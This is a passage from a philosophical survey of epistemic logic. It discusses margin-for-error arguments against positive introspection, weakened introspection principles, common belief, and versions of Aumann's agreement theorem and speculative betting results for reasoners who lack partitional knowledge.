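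This removes the contradiction, but even one round gives Ann too much knowledge. When the tree is 5 metres tall, she can tell by looking that it is neither 3 nor 7. If she knew that she could tell this by looking, she could infer from the restricted premise, which works in both directions, that the tree is neither 4 nor 6. She would then know its exact height just by reflecting on the limits of her sight. Geanakoplos's correction has the same effect, because her possibility sets are all different, so every cell would contain a single height. Ann would have to know exactly which heights she can't rule out, whereas the ozone scientist only had to notice that she had detected nothing.

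Sharon and Spectre accept that reflection can extend what a person knows by sight, and with a less tidy margin reflection would extend that knowledge by less. But it is hard to see why reflection should make her estimate more accurate.

### Inexact knowledge with both axioms

Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, also object to the reflective premise. According to Bonnay and Égré, the worry is that Williamson assumes a person's knowledge of her own visual knowledge has the same kind of margin for error as the visual knowledge itself. Ann's poor eyesight need not limit what she can tell about her own mind just because it limits what she can tell about trees.

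Bonnay and Égré build this idea into a "centered" semantics. The usual way to check whether Ann knows at 5 that she knows E is to take each height she regards as possible and ask what she would know there. At 4 she would not know E, so at 5 she does not know that she knows it. In the centered semantics, we always go back to the actual height. Ann knows E at 5, so "Ann knows E" also counts as true when we consider 4 and 6, and she therefore knows that she knows E. Likewise, at 4 she does not know E, so she knows that she does not. They prove that with this method the logic of fixed-margin models is S5, even though the possibility sets still overlap.

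The drawback is that K no longer operates on events. "The tree is 5 metres tall" and "Ann knows that the tree is between 4 and 6 metres tall" are both true only at 5, so they express the same event, yet at 5 she knows the second and not the first. Halpern's restricted connection between knowledge and belief had the same drawback. In his work on vagueness, he too keeps both introspection axioms. *Vagueness and Introspection* describes an exact correspondence between his semantics and the centered one. Halpern, however, attributes the failure of transitivity more to people's reports of what they perceive than to perception itself.

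Bonnay and Égré show that the usual method works again with more complicated states. In our example, a state could list both the height of the tree and how tall it looks to Ann, with the two differing by at most a metre. If she always knows how tall it looks, her knowledge comes from a partition, and the tree looks equally tall in all the states of a cell. When it looks 5 metres tall, she knows that its height is between 4 and 6 metres, and she knows that she knows this, even though her sight is still inexact.

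Whether this describes real observers depends on whether they know exactly how things look to them. Bonnay and Égré treat the choice of semantics as a question for psychology. They also offer a graded version, in which each of the first few levels of self-knowledge is harder to reach than the last and any further levels follow automatically.

### Normal conditions and ideal reasoners

Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, asks whether positive introspection could hold if states were richer. Ann now looks at an unmarked clock with a single hand. A state can include the position of the hand and anything about Ann, such as a tendency to see better near the top of the dial. Williamson assumes that the model as a whole looks the same when we rotate it, and that nearby positions are at least as hard to tell apart as distant ones. He also assumes that Ann can rule out some position,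 and that she cannot detect a certain small rotation of her whole situation. Enough small rotations lead from the actual position to the one she can rule out. By symmetry, she could not detect any single step. If possibility were transitive, she could not detect the whole series either, so possibility is not transitive and positive introspection fails.

This argument does not apply to the model with appearances, because the last assumption is false in that model. If the appearance changes with every small rotation and Ann always knows the appearance, she can detect every such change. Williamson replies that a state is not easy to read just because it is internal. Even if Ann had a perfect picture of the clock in her brain, she would still have to work out what time the picture shows.

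Williamson makes the same complaint about a defence of positive introspection by Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker, who explain knowledge as information that a person's state carries when conditions are normal. Suppose that under normal conditions Ann is in a certain state only if the tree is between 4 and 6 metres tall. If this connection holds in every possible case, her state also carries the information that she knows the tree's height to be in that range. Williamson objects that what is normal can change. Shortly after women gained the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. He also shows that in a simple version of the account, people have negative introspection as well whenever conditions are normal, which most defenders of positive introspection would not want.

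Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow suggest that Ann could reason directly from "the tree is between 4 and 6 metres tall" to "I know that it is". The conclusion is true whenever she knows the premise. But she knows the conclusion only if she is also right in other cases where she forms the belief on the same basis. Williamson argues that on the symmetrical clock, "the same basis" must either cover every rotation of Ann's situation, which makes the test too hard, or distinguish between even the closest rotations, which makes it too easy. "A similar basis" would be more reasonable, but similarity is not transitive, so Ann could know something without knowing it in all the similar cases.

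A simpler defence appeals to idealisation. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada quote Hintikka's view that whatever justifies a person in saying "I know" also justifies her in saying "I know that I know". They also mention the defence that positive introspection is one of the idealisations epistemic logic makes anyway. But the usual idealisation concerns reasoning, and Ann in the height model already draws every consequence of what she knows. Her eyesight would not improve if she reasoned better, and Williamson notes that reasoning worse would not make up for it either. Positive introspection requires idealising her access to her own knowledge. This is reasonable for a player who is told which cell she is in, but it assumes away the problem in cases of inexact sight.

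Social-science models in which people have endless layers of knowledge about knowledge have been successful, and Greco also argues that this success counts against theories that rule such layers out. *Uncommon Knowledge*, a dissertation on such models, replies that a simplified model can reveal the structure of a situation without describing people's psychology accurately. That seems right, and it means economists can use partitions without claiming that observers like Ann have them.

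### Could Ann have known that she knew?

A critic of positive introspection might still accept the weaker principle that if Ann knows something, she *could* have known that she knows it. Whatever stops her, such as poor eyesight or never having thought about knowledge, could have been otherwise. San studies this principle together with its negative counterpart, that if Ann does not know something, she could have known that she does not know it.

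San notes that some arguments for the first principle also support the second. It sounds wrong to assert that it is raining and add that you don't know whether you know it. One explanation is that people should assert only what they know, and nobody could know such a thing. This explanation requires that whoever knows E cannot rule out that she knows that she knows E. It sounds equally wrong to decline to say whether it is raining and add that, for all you know, you know that it is. A similar explanation supports a version of the negative principle. The height model violates the first requirement, because KKE is empty. At 5, Ann knows that the tree is between 4 and 6 metres tall and also knows that she does not know that she knows it.

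The earlier proof that the two weakened principles entail both introspection axioms assumed positive introspection, but San derives it too. The other assumptions are unchanged, and LE is again the event that Ann cannot rule out E. Let F be the event that E is true but she does not know that she knows LE.

1. If F is true, she cannot rule it out, so LF is true. By the negative principle, she could have known LF.
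2. Two uses of the positive principle give a possible situation in which she knows that she knows that she knows LF, which we write KKKLF.
3. F entails E, so KKKLE also holds in that situation.
4. F also entails that KKLE is false. So in the same situation she knows that she cannot rule out the falsity of KKLE, which by truth means that KKKLE is false.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so F is impossible and E ⊆ KKLE. Truth then gives Hintikka's principle, E ⊆ KLE, whose other form is LKE ⊆ E. Substituting KE for E in E ⊆ KKLE gives KE ⊆ KKLKE. Since LKE ⊆ E, monotonicity gives KE ⊆ KKE, which is positive introspection. Negative introspection then follows as before.

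Someone convinced by Williamson must therefore give up at least one of the weakened principles. Either can hold without the other and without the full axioms. The positive one holds if, for each height n, we add a state n\* at which the tree is n metres tall and Ann sees perfectly, so that P(n\*) = {n\*}, and include n\* in P(n). Whatever she knows at 5 she also knows at 5\*, where she knows that she knows it. Positive introspection still fails at 5, because she cannot rule out being at 4. But she also cannot rule out that her sight is perfect, so she no longer knows that it has a margin for error.

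San shows that the weakened positive principle conflicts with knowing about the margin at enough levels. Suppose the margin is one inch. Ann knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall, and she knows that, for all she knows, it is 100 inches tall. If she also knows that she knows about the margin, and so on through enough levels, she can work out that she lacks hundredth-order knowledge that the tree is not 1 inch tall. She then knows the conjunction that the tree is not 1 inch tall and that she lacks hundredth-order knowledge of this. Applying the weakened principle ninety-nine times gives a possible situation in which she has hundredth-order knowledge of the whole conjunction. In that situation she has hundredth-order knowledge of the first half, which contradicts the second half.

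A defender could deny that anyone has so many levels of knowledge about the margin. This answer is natural for someone who rejects positive introspection, since on Williamson's account people who know something tend to lack the higher levels of knowledge about it. In the height model, Ann has all those levels only because we gave her the same margin at every state.

A critic can challenge the negative principle with a version of the sceptical argument about brains in vats. To refute the principle, the critic needs a bad case that nobody in it could possibly recognise. San doubts that such a case is easy to find, because even a brain in a vat could learn of its situation by divine revelation.

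San also applies the result to introspection itself, imagined as a procedure that searches Ann's memory and reports, for any proposition, whether she knows it. If the procedure always gave a correct answer and Ann could always come to know what it reported, both weakened principles would hold, and therefore both introspection axioms would too. So if Ann ever knows something without knowing that she knows it, no such procedure is available to her.

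## Two or more people: common belief, agreement and bets

The introspection axioms can also be applied to groups. An event E is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. We write K\*E for the event that E is common knowledge. Aumann proves in Corollaries 2.7 and 2.8 of *Interactive epistemology I* that if each person's knowledge obeys S5, K\* does too. Common belief, written B\*, is defined the same way, with "believes" in place of "knows". It can lack negative introspection even when each person's belief has it.

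### What a group inherits

Suppose Ann again learns whether the number on a die is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6, while Bob learns whether it is 1, one of 2, 3 and 4, or one of 5 and 6. If the number is 1, both know that it is at most 2. This is not common knowledge, because Ann cannot rule out 2, and if the number were 2, Bob could not rule out 4. They have common knowledge only that the number is at most 4.

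Let P\*(ω) be the set of states we can reach from ω in one or more moves, where each move goes from a state to one that somebody regards as possible there. An event E is common knowledge at ω when P\*(ω) ⊆ E. Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, pictures the states as a field, with red fences around one person's cells and blue fences around the other's. We may climb a red fence or a blue fence, but we must stop where the two coincide.

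When everyone has a partition, we can reverse every move, so the sets P\*(ω) form a partition too, and common knowledge obeys S5. With belief, some moves go only one way, so common belief may lack negative introspection. But one series of moves followed by another is still a series of moves, so common belief always has positive introspection, as Bonanno and Nehring (1995) point out in *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief*.

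### A misspelt name

*Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring 1998) gives an example about a philosopher, here called Ann, whose surname is Rabinowicz. Bob thinks it is Rabinowizc and takes this to be common belief between them.

| State | Spelling | Ann regards as possible | Bob regards as possible | P\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Rabinowicz | α | β | α, β |
| β | Rabinowizc | β | β | β |

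Ann's and Bob's beliefs obey KD45, and Ann's are always true. Let E be {β}, the event that the name is Rabinowizc. At α, E is not common belief, because Ann does not believe it. That fact is not common belief either, because Bob believes that E is common belief. In symbols, B\*E is {β}, its complement is {α}, and B\*¬B\*E is empty.

The sets P\* have the same shape as the possibility sets of the scientist who missed an absent signal, but neither person here has overlooked anything about their own mind. Bob's mistake about Ann's mind is enough to produce this shape.

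Bonanno and Nehring (1999), in *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, find exactly what is missing. When everyone's beliefs obey KD45, common belief has negative introspection if and only if, for every person i and every event E,

BᵢB\*E ⊆ B\*E.

In words, anyone who believes that E is common belief is right. Bob breaks this rule at α.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose common belief has negative introspection and E is not common belief. Then it is common belief that E is not common belief, so Bob believes that E is not common belief. Since his beliefs are consistent, he does not believe that E is common belief.

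For the converse, assume the condition and suppose again that E is not common belief. Then Bob does not believe that E is common belief, and by his own negative introspection he believes that he does not believe it. He also believes that if E were common belief, he would believe that it was, because this holds at every state. He therefore believes that E is not common belief. The same reasoning applies to everyone else wherever E is not common belief, so the event ¬B\*E is self-evident to all of them and hence common belief wherever it holds.

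People can wrongly think that an event is common belief, as Bob does, but they cannot wrongly think that it is not. If E is common belief, everyone believes that it is, so by consistency nobody believes that it is not. The one-person case allows the opposite error. With consistency and negative introspection, Ann could wrongly think that she lacked a belief, but not that she had one.

Bonanno and Nehring (1995) prove that a weaker-looking condition is also equivalent: if somebody believes that E is common belief, then nobody believes that E is false. The proof assumes consistency and negative introspection for each person but does not use individual positive introspection.

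The truth axiom would guarantee all of this, but it is a much stronger assumption for a group than for one person. Bonanno and Nehring note in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs* that under this axiom, if Bob believes that Ann believes E, he must also believe E. Because the axiom holds at every state, it is common knowledge that everyone's beliefs are true.

Their own condition still allows a lot of disagreement. In another version of the example there are three states, and the name is Rabinowizc at both β and γ. Ann regards only α as possible at α and β, and only γ at γ. Bob always regards β and γ as possible, so at α he is still wrong about the name, but he no longer assumes that Ann agrees with him. Every state can now be reached from every other, so only Ω is common belief and negative introspection holds. Yet it is common belief that Ann is certain the state is not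 β and that Bob is not certain of this. Both would accept a bet in which Bob pays Ann if the state is not β and Ann pays Bob far more if it is.

### Agreement without partitions

Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) shows that this sort of disagreement cannot arise between two people who have partitions and a common prior. If each person conditions the prior on their own cell, and their posteriors for an event F are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

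To prove this for partitions, let M be the set P\*(ω) at the actual state ω. M is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition, and F has the same share q of the prior probability of each cell, so F also has share q of the probability of M. By the same argument, if Bob's posterior is r, F has share r of the probability of M. This share does not depend on how we divide M, so q and r are equal.

In *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, Samet (1990) proves that truth and positive introspection are enough for the agreement theorem. His proof uses the conclusion of Aumann's derivation, positive introspection, but not its less plausible premise, negative introspection.

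Without a partition, Ann's possibility sets can overlap, so we cannot just add them up. Samet sorts the states into classes, putting two states in the same class when Ann has the same possibility set at both. Suppose there are finitely many states, all with positive probability. Positive introspection implies that Ann's possibility set at any state x in P(ω) lies inside P(ω). Truth implies that this set contains every state in the same class as x. So P(ω) consists of whole classes: the class of ω and perhaps some classes with smaller possibility sets.

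We now work upwards from the smallest possibility sets. Each of these is a single class, so F has share q of it. F also has share q of each larger possibility set and of the smaller classes inside it, so F has share q of what is left when we remove those classes. For example, suppose four states are equally likely, and Ann's possibility set is {1, 2} at states 1 and 2 and {1, 2, 3, 4} at states 3 and 4. If she always gives F probability one half, F contains exactly one of states 1 and 2 and exactly two of the four states, so it contains exactly one of states 3 and 4. F therefore has share q of every class, and so of M, and the proof ends as before.

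Truth alone is not enough. Take three equally likely states, and let Bob always regard all of them as possible. Ann's possibility sets are

P(1) = P(2) = {1, 2}, P(3) = {2, 3}.

Let F be {1, 3}. At every state, Ann gives F probability one half and Bob gives it two thirds, so both posteriors are common knowledge. Positive introspection fails at 3 because Ann rules out 1 there but cannot rule out 2, and at 2 she could not rule out 1. The set of states she considers possible at 3, {2, 3}, therefore contains only part of the class {1, 2}, and the subtraction step fails.

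With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest possibility set to start from. Samet avoids this by assuming that everything a person knows at a state follows from finitely many things she knows. He later showed that without a restriction of this kind, truth and positive introspection do not guarantee agreement.

His 1990 paper also explains why a person with limited abilities might have positive but not negative introspection. Suppose Ann can know only sentences up to some level of complexity. She does not know any sentence φ above that level. But "Ann does not know φ" is at least as complex as φ, so she cannot know that either. Positive introspection can still hold if "Ann knows that she knows φ" is no more complex than "Ann knows φ". That assumption is generous, but a similar assumption about knowledge of ignorance would not save negative introspection, because φ itself is already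 too complex for Ann to know.

### Having good introspection is not enough

In the three-state model, Ann's introspection is perfect at state 1, because her possibility set is {1, 2} at both state 1 and state 2. She and Bob still disagree at state 1, because Bob cannot rule out state 3, where her introspection fails.

The agreement theorem requires common knowledge of four things: which prior people share, that they update by conditioning, that they are positively introspective, and that the information they update on is true. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that if any one of these is not common knowledge, people can agree to disagree even if they share a prior and meet the other three conditions at the actual state.

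One of these examples is about priors and can be described using the die. Ann's cells are again {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and Bob learns only whether the number is at most 3. Ann always has the uniform prior. Bob has the uniform prior when the number is at most 3, but otherwise his prior gives probability 4/9 to 5 and 1/9 to each other number. Let F be the event that the number is even. Ann always gives F probability 1/2. Bob always gives it 1/3, since two of his three possible numbers are odd and equally likely to the even one when the number is at most 3, and the even numbers have 2/9 of the total 6/9 when it is more than 3. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge. At 1, Ann and Bob have the same prior and both know this. But it is not common knowledge that they have the same prior, because Bob cannot rule out 3, where Ann could not rule out 4, and at 4 their priors differ.

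Lederman uses such cases to defend the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational opinion. Scientists and jurors who know each other's opinions well often still disagree, and the agreement theorem seems to imply that they started from different priors or are irrational. The examples show that they may instead share a prior without this being common knowledge. Each member of a jury may reason well, but it seems much less likely to be common knowledge among them that they all do.

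### Lederman's correction of Geanakoplos

Geanakoplos tried to replace positive introspection with a weaker condition called balancedness. It requires that we can build every self-evident event by adding and subtracting multiples of the person's possibility sets, so that each state inside the event counts once and each state outside it counts zero times. This ensures that if F has share q of each set we use, it also has share q of the event. Truth and positive introspection imply balancedness, because they allow the subtractions in Samet's proof. Geanakoplos's Theorem 6 states that truth and balancedness are enough for agreement.

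In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, Lederman shows that they are not. The counterexample adds states 4 and 5 to the three-state model, and all five states are equally likely. Bob can tell only whether the state is one of the original three. Ann's possibility sets at those three are unchanged, and at the new states they are

P(4) = {4, 5}, P(5) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

At 1, 2 and 3, Ann still gives {1, 3} probability one half and Bob still gives it two thirds, and these probabilities are common knowledge there. But Ann's possibility sets are now balanced. We get {1, 2, 3} by subtracting her possibility set at 4 from her possibility set at 5, which contains all five states.

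This construction satisfies the definition but has nothing to do with Ann's opinions at 1, 2 and 3. It uses possibility sets that she has only at 4 and 5, where her probability for {1, 3} is different. Geanakoplos's proof assumes that we never need a possibility set that extends outside the event. Given truth, this assumption is correct if we can only add sets, because nothing could cancel the extra states, but it is wrong if we can also subtract sets.

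Lederman's repair, local balancedness, allows only the possibility sets the person has at states inside the event. The agreement theorem holds under this condition, and Lederman extends it to some infinite models and to some people with false beliefs. Truth and positive introspection imply local balancedness when there are finitely many states, so the error does not affect Samet's theorem.

### When somebody may be wrong

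Samet also proves a version without the truth axiom. Positive introspection alone guarantees agreement if no possibility set is empty and the prior assigns probability zero to the states at which somebody "knows" something false. We can then delete those states without changing anybody's posterior, and the truth axiom holds at the remaining states.

Agreement can fail without the condition on the prior. Suppose the shared prior makes states 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, Ann always regards all three as possible, and Bob always regards only 1 and 2 as possible. Both have positive introspection. Ann gives {3} probability one third and Bob gives it zero, and these posteriors are common belief. They agree only if the shared prior gives state 3 probability zero.

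Collins thinks this requirement makes the theorem useless. He argues that game theorists should study belief, because rational people sometimes receive misleading evidence, and being right every time takes luck as well as rationality. He calls {3} a doxastic blindspot for Bob. If the state is 3, Bob is wrong to rule it out, and Ann can coherently believe that he is making this mistake, but he cannot.

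Collins proves an agreement theorem for common belief on the assumption that people give zero prior probability to their own blindspots. His test for common belief is stricter than the usual one, and by it {β} would not be common belief at β in the example of the misspelt name, but the theorem also holds with the usual definition. He is willing to grant the assumption about blindspots, but if Ann and Bob have the same prior, Ann must also give zero probability to Bob's blindspots, and she has no reason to do so. Suppose instead that Bob's prior gives one half to each of 1 and 2, while Ann's gives one third to each of the three states. They then disagree about {1}, and can continue to do so because Ann suspects that Bob was wrong to rule out 3.

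An economist could reply that people are never wrong about how things look to them, so if they update only on appearances, they will never be certain of anything false. Collins answers that we want people in our models to have beliefs about ordinary objects, and that philosophers have repeatedly failed to get from appearances to such beliefs. This answer seems too quick, since Ann could give a high probability to facts about a tree from how it looks, without being certain of them. But the economist's reply does limit the evidence people can be certain of to how things look to them, and people are often certain of much more.

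Lederman finds the same assumption implicit in many models that officially allow false beliefs, including one by Bonanno and Nehring. These models condition the prior on the event that a person has the beliefs she has. Bob has the same beliefs at all three states, so conditioning on that event would give state 3 probability one third, although he is certain that it is not the true state. The model is consistent only if the prior gives state 3 probability zero. Lederman objects that people should condition on what they believe, and that the usual method in effect brings back the truth axiom. Fukuda's combination of requirements on the prior had the same effect for a single person.

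Bonanno and Nehring reach a related result for models with both knowledge and belief. Each person's beliefs coincide with her knowledge if three conditions hold. First, it is common knowledge that whoever believes something to be common belief knows that it is. Second, it is common knowledge that whatever is common belief is true. Third, people do not disagree in a way that would permit unlimited gains from betting. This result is a group version of the collapse of belief into knowledge in the professor's case, but it does not assume that certainty feels like knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring think the least plausible assumption is that whatever is common belief is true.

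### A bet that always looks good

Truth and positive introspection prevent people from agreeing to disagree, but they do not prevent them from making foolish bets. In an example of Geanakoplos's, the possibility sets are

P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {b, c}.

We can illustrate this with his earlier example, in which Ann disregards bad reports. In state a, only the first report is good, in b both are, and in c only the second is. The prior probabilities of a, b and c are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Somebody offers Ann a bet that pays her 1 in b and costs her 1 in a or c.

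| State | Probability she gives to b | Gain she expects | Gain she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/5 | 1/5 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 3/5 | 1/5 | −1 |

She expects to gain at every state, so she always bets. But her average actual gain, weighted by the prior, is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. Without any reports, she would have calculated this and refused to bet. Bob, who has no information, expects to gain 1/7 by taking the other side. Both always want to bet, and this is common knowledge.

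Truth and positive introspection both hold here. Negative introspection fails because at a Ann does not know {b} and does not know that she doesn't. For all she knows, the state is b, where she would know {b}. Geanakoplos singles out a condition weaker than negative introspection. He calls possibility sets *nested* if, for any two of them, either they share no state or one contains the other. Ann's sets are not nested, because {a, b} and {b, c} share b but neither contains the other.

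The bet does not contradict the agreement theorem. Ann's probability for b varies between 3/5 and 1, so her willingness to bet is common knowledge but her probability is not. The proof of the theorem also depends on subtraction, which works for equal shares but not for gains that are merely positive. Ann expects to gain both when she regards a and b as possible and when she regards only b as possible. But subtracting b from {a, b} leaves a, where she loses. To rule out bets of this kind when they are common knowledge, Geanakoplos requires that we can build every self-evident event by adding possibility sets, without subtracting any. Here we can build Ω only by adding {a, b} and {b, c} and subtracting {b}, which we would otherwise count twice.

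Nestedness is enough for this, and Geanakoplos interprets it as a condition on memory. Ann may remember more reports at some times than at others, but she must always remember them in the same order. Suppose she remembers reports only up to the first bad one. Then P(c) becomes {a, b, c}, and the other two possibility sets stay the same. At c she now expects to lose 1/7 and refuses the bet. She accepts it at a and b, and her average gain is 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7. She still disregards bad news, but nobody can profit by offering her the bet.

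If the bet need not be common knowledge, positive introspection matters too. In another of Geanakoplos's examples, there are three equally likely states, a, b and c. At a and c, Ann considers all three possible, but at b she considers only b and c possible. These sets are nested. The bet pays her 3 at c and costs her 2 otherwise. At a and c she expects to lose 1/3, so she refuses. At b she expects to gain 1/2, so she accepts and loses 2. Bob can safely offer the bet every time, because she accepts it only at b. Positive introspection fails there, because she knows that the state is not a but does not know that she knows this. Geanakoplos proves that truth, positive introspection and nestedness together rule out speculative bets in equilibrium, whether or not the bets are common knowledge.

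The first set of possibility sets also causes trouble in games. In 1987 Aumann proved that if players have full introspection and a common prior, and the game and their rationality are common knowledge, their actions form a correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain on average by replacing one of her actions with another every time she would have chosen it. Lederman gives a counterexample for players with only truth and positive introspection. The states are equally likely, and Bob, who always knows the state, plays "up" at a and c and "down" at b. Ann gets 2 from playing "right" against "up", 3 from playing "left" against "down", and nothing otherwise. At a and c she thinks Bob is equally likely to play either action, so she expects 1.5 from "left" and 1 from "right". At b she is certain "left" is better. She therefore always plays "left" and averages 1, although always playing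 "right" would average 4/3.

### Pooling what people know

Ann could do better if she talked to someone with better introspection. The December 2026 version of Michele Crescenzi's *Group knowledge and individual introspection* studies distributed knowledge, which is what people come to know if they honestly tell each other everything they know. The usual method is to intersect the members' possibility sets, so a state remains possible for the group only if every member regards it as possible.

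This method gives the right answer for partitions, but it can miss inferences when somebody lacks introspection. Let Bob be the scientist who does not notice the absence of gamma rays, and let Carol have full introspection but no information about the ozone layer. When the layer is intact, Bob and Carol each consider both states possible, so the intersection contains both. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she notices that he does not know that the layer is disintegrating. She can then infer that it is intact, which Bob had missed, and tell him.

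Carol could help Ann in the same way. If Ann reports only that the state is a or b, Carol can infer that it is a, since at b Ann would have reported b. Carol would then advise her not to bet. An opponent who heard the same report could make the same inference and accept the bet only when Ann would lose, so Ann has to be careful whom she tells. Carol's inference assumes that Carol knows what Ann would have known at each state, the kind of knowledge Moscati and Aumann disagreed about.

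In larger groups, Crescenzi considers people with full introspection, people with only positive introspection, and people with neither. These three levels include seven types of reasoner, because without partitions a person's conclusions can depend on the order of her inferences. Two people with the same level of introspection can therefore hear the same reports and come to know different things.

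In some groups, one member can make every inference that anyone else can make, so the others only need to tell that person what they know. In all other groups, exactly two members are needed. Everyone else tells these two what they know, and the two share their own initial knowledge with each other. Each then works out what follows and tells the other their conclusions. This way, a group can come to know something that no member could have inferred just from hearing what everyone knew at the start.
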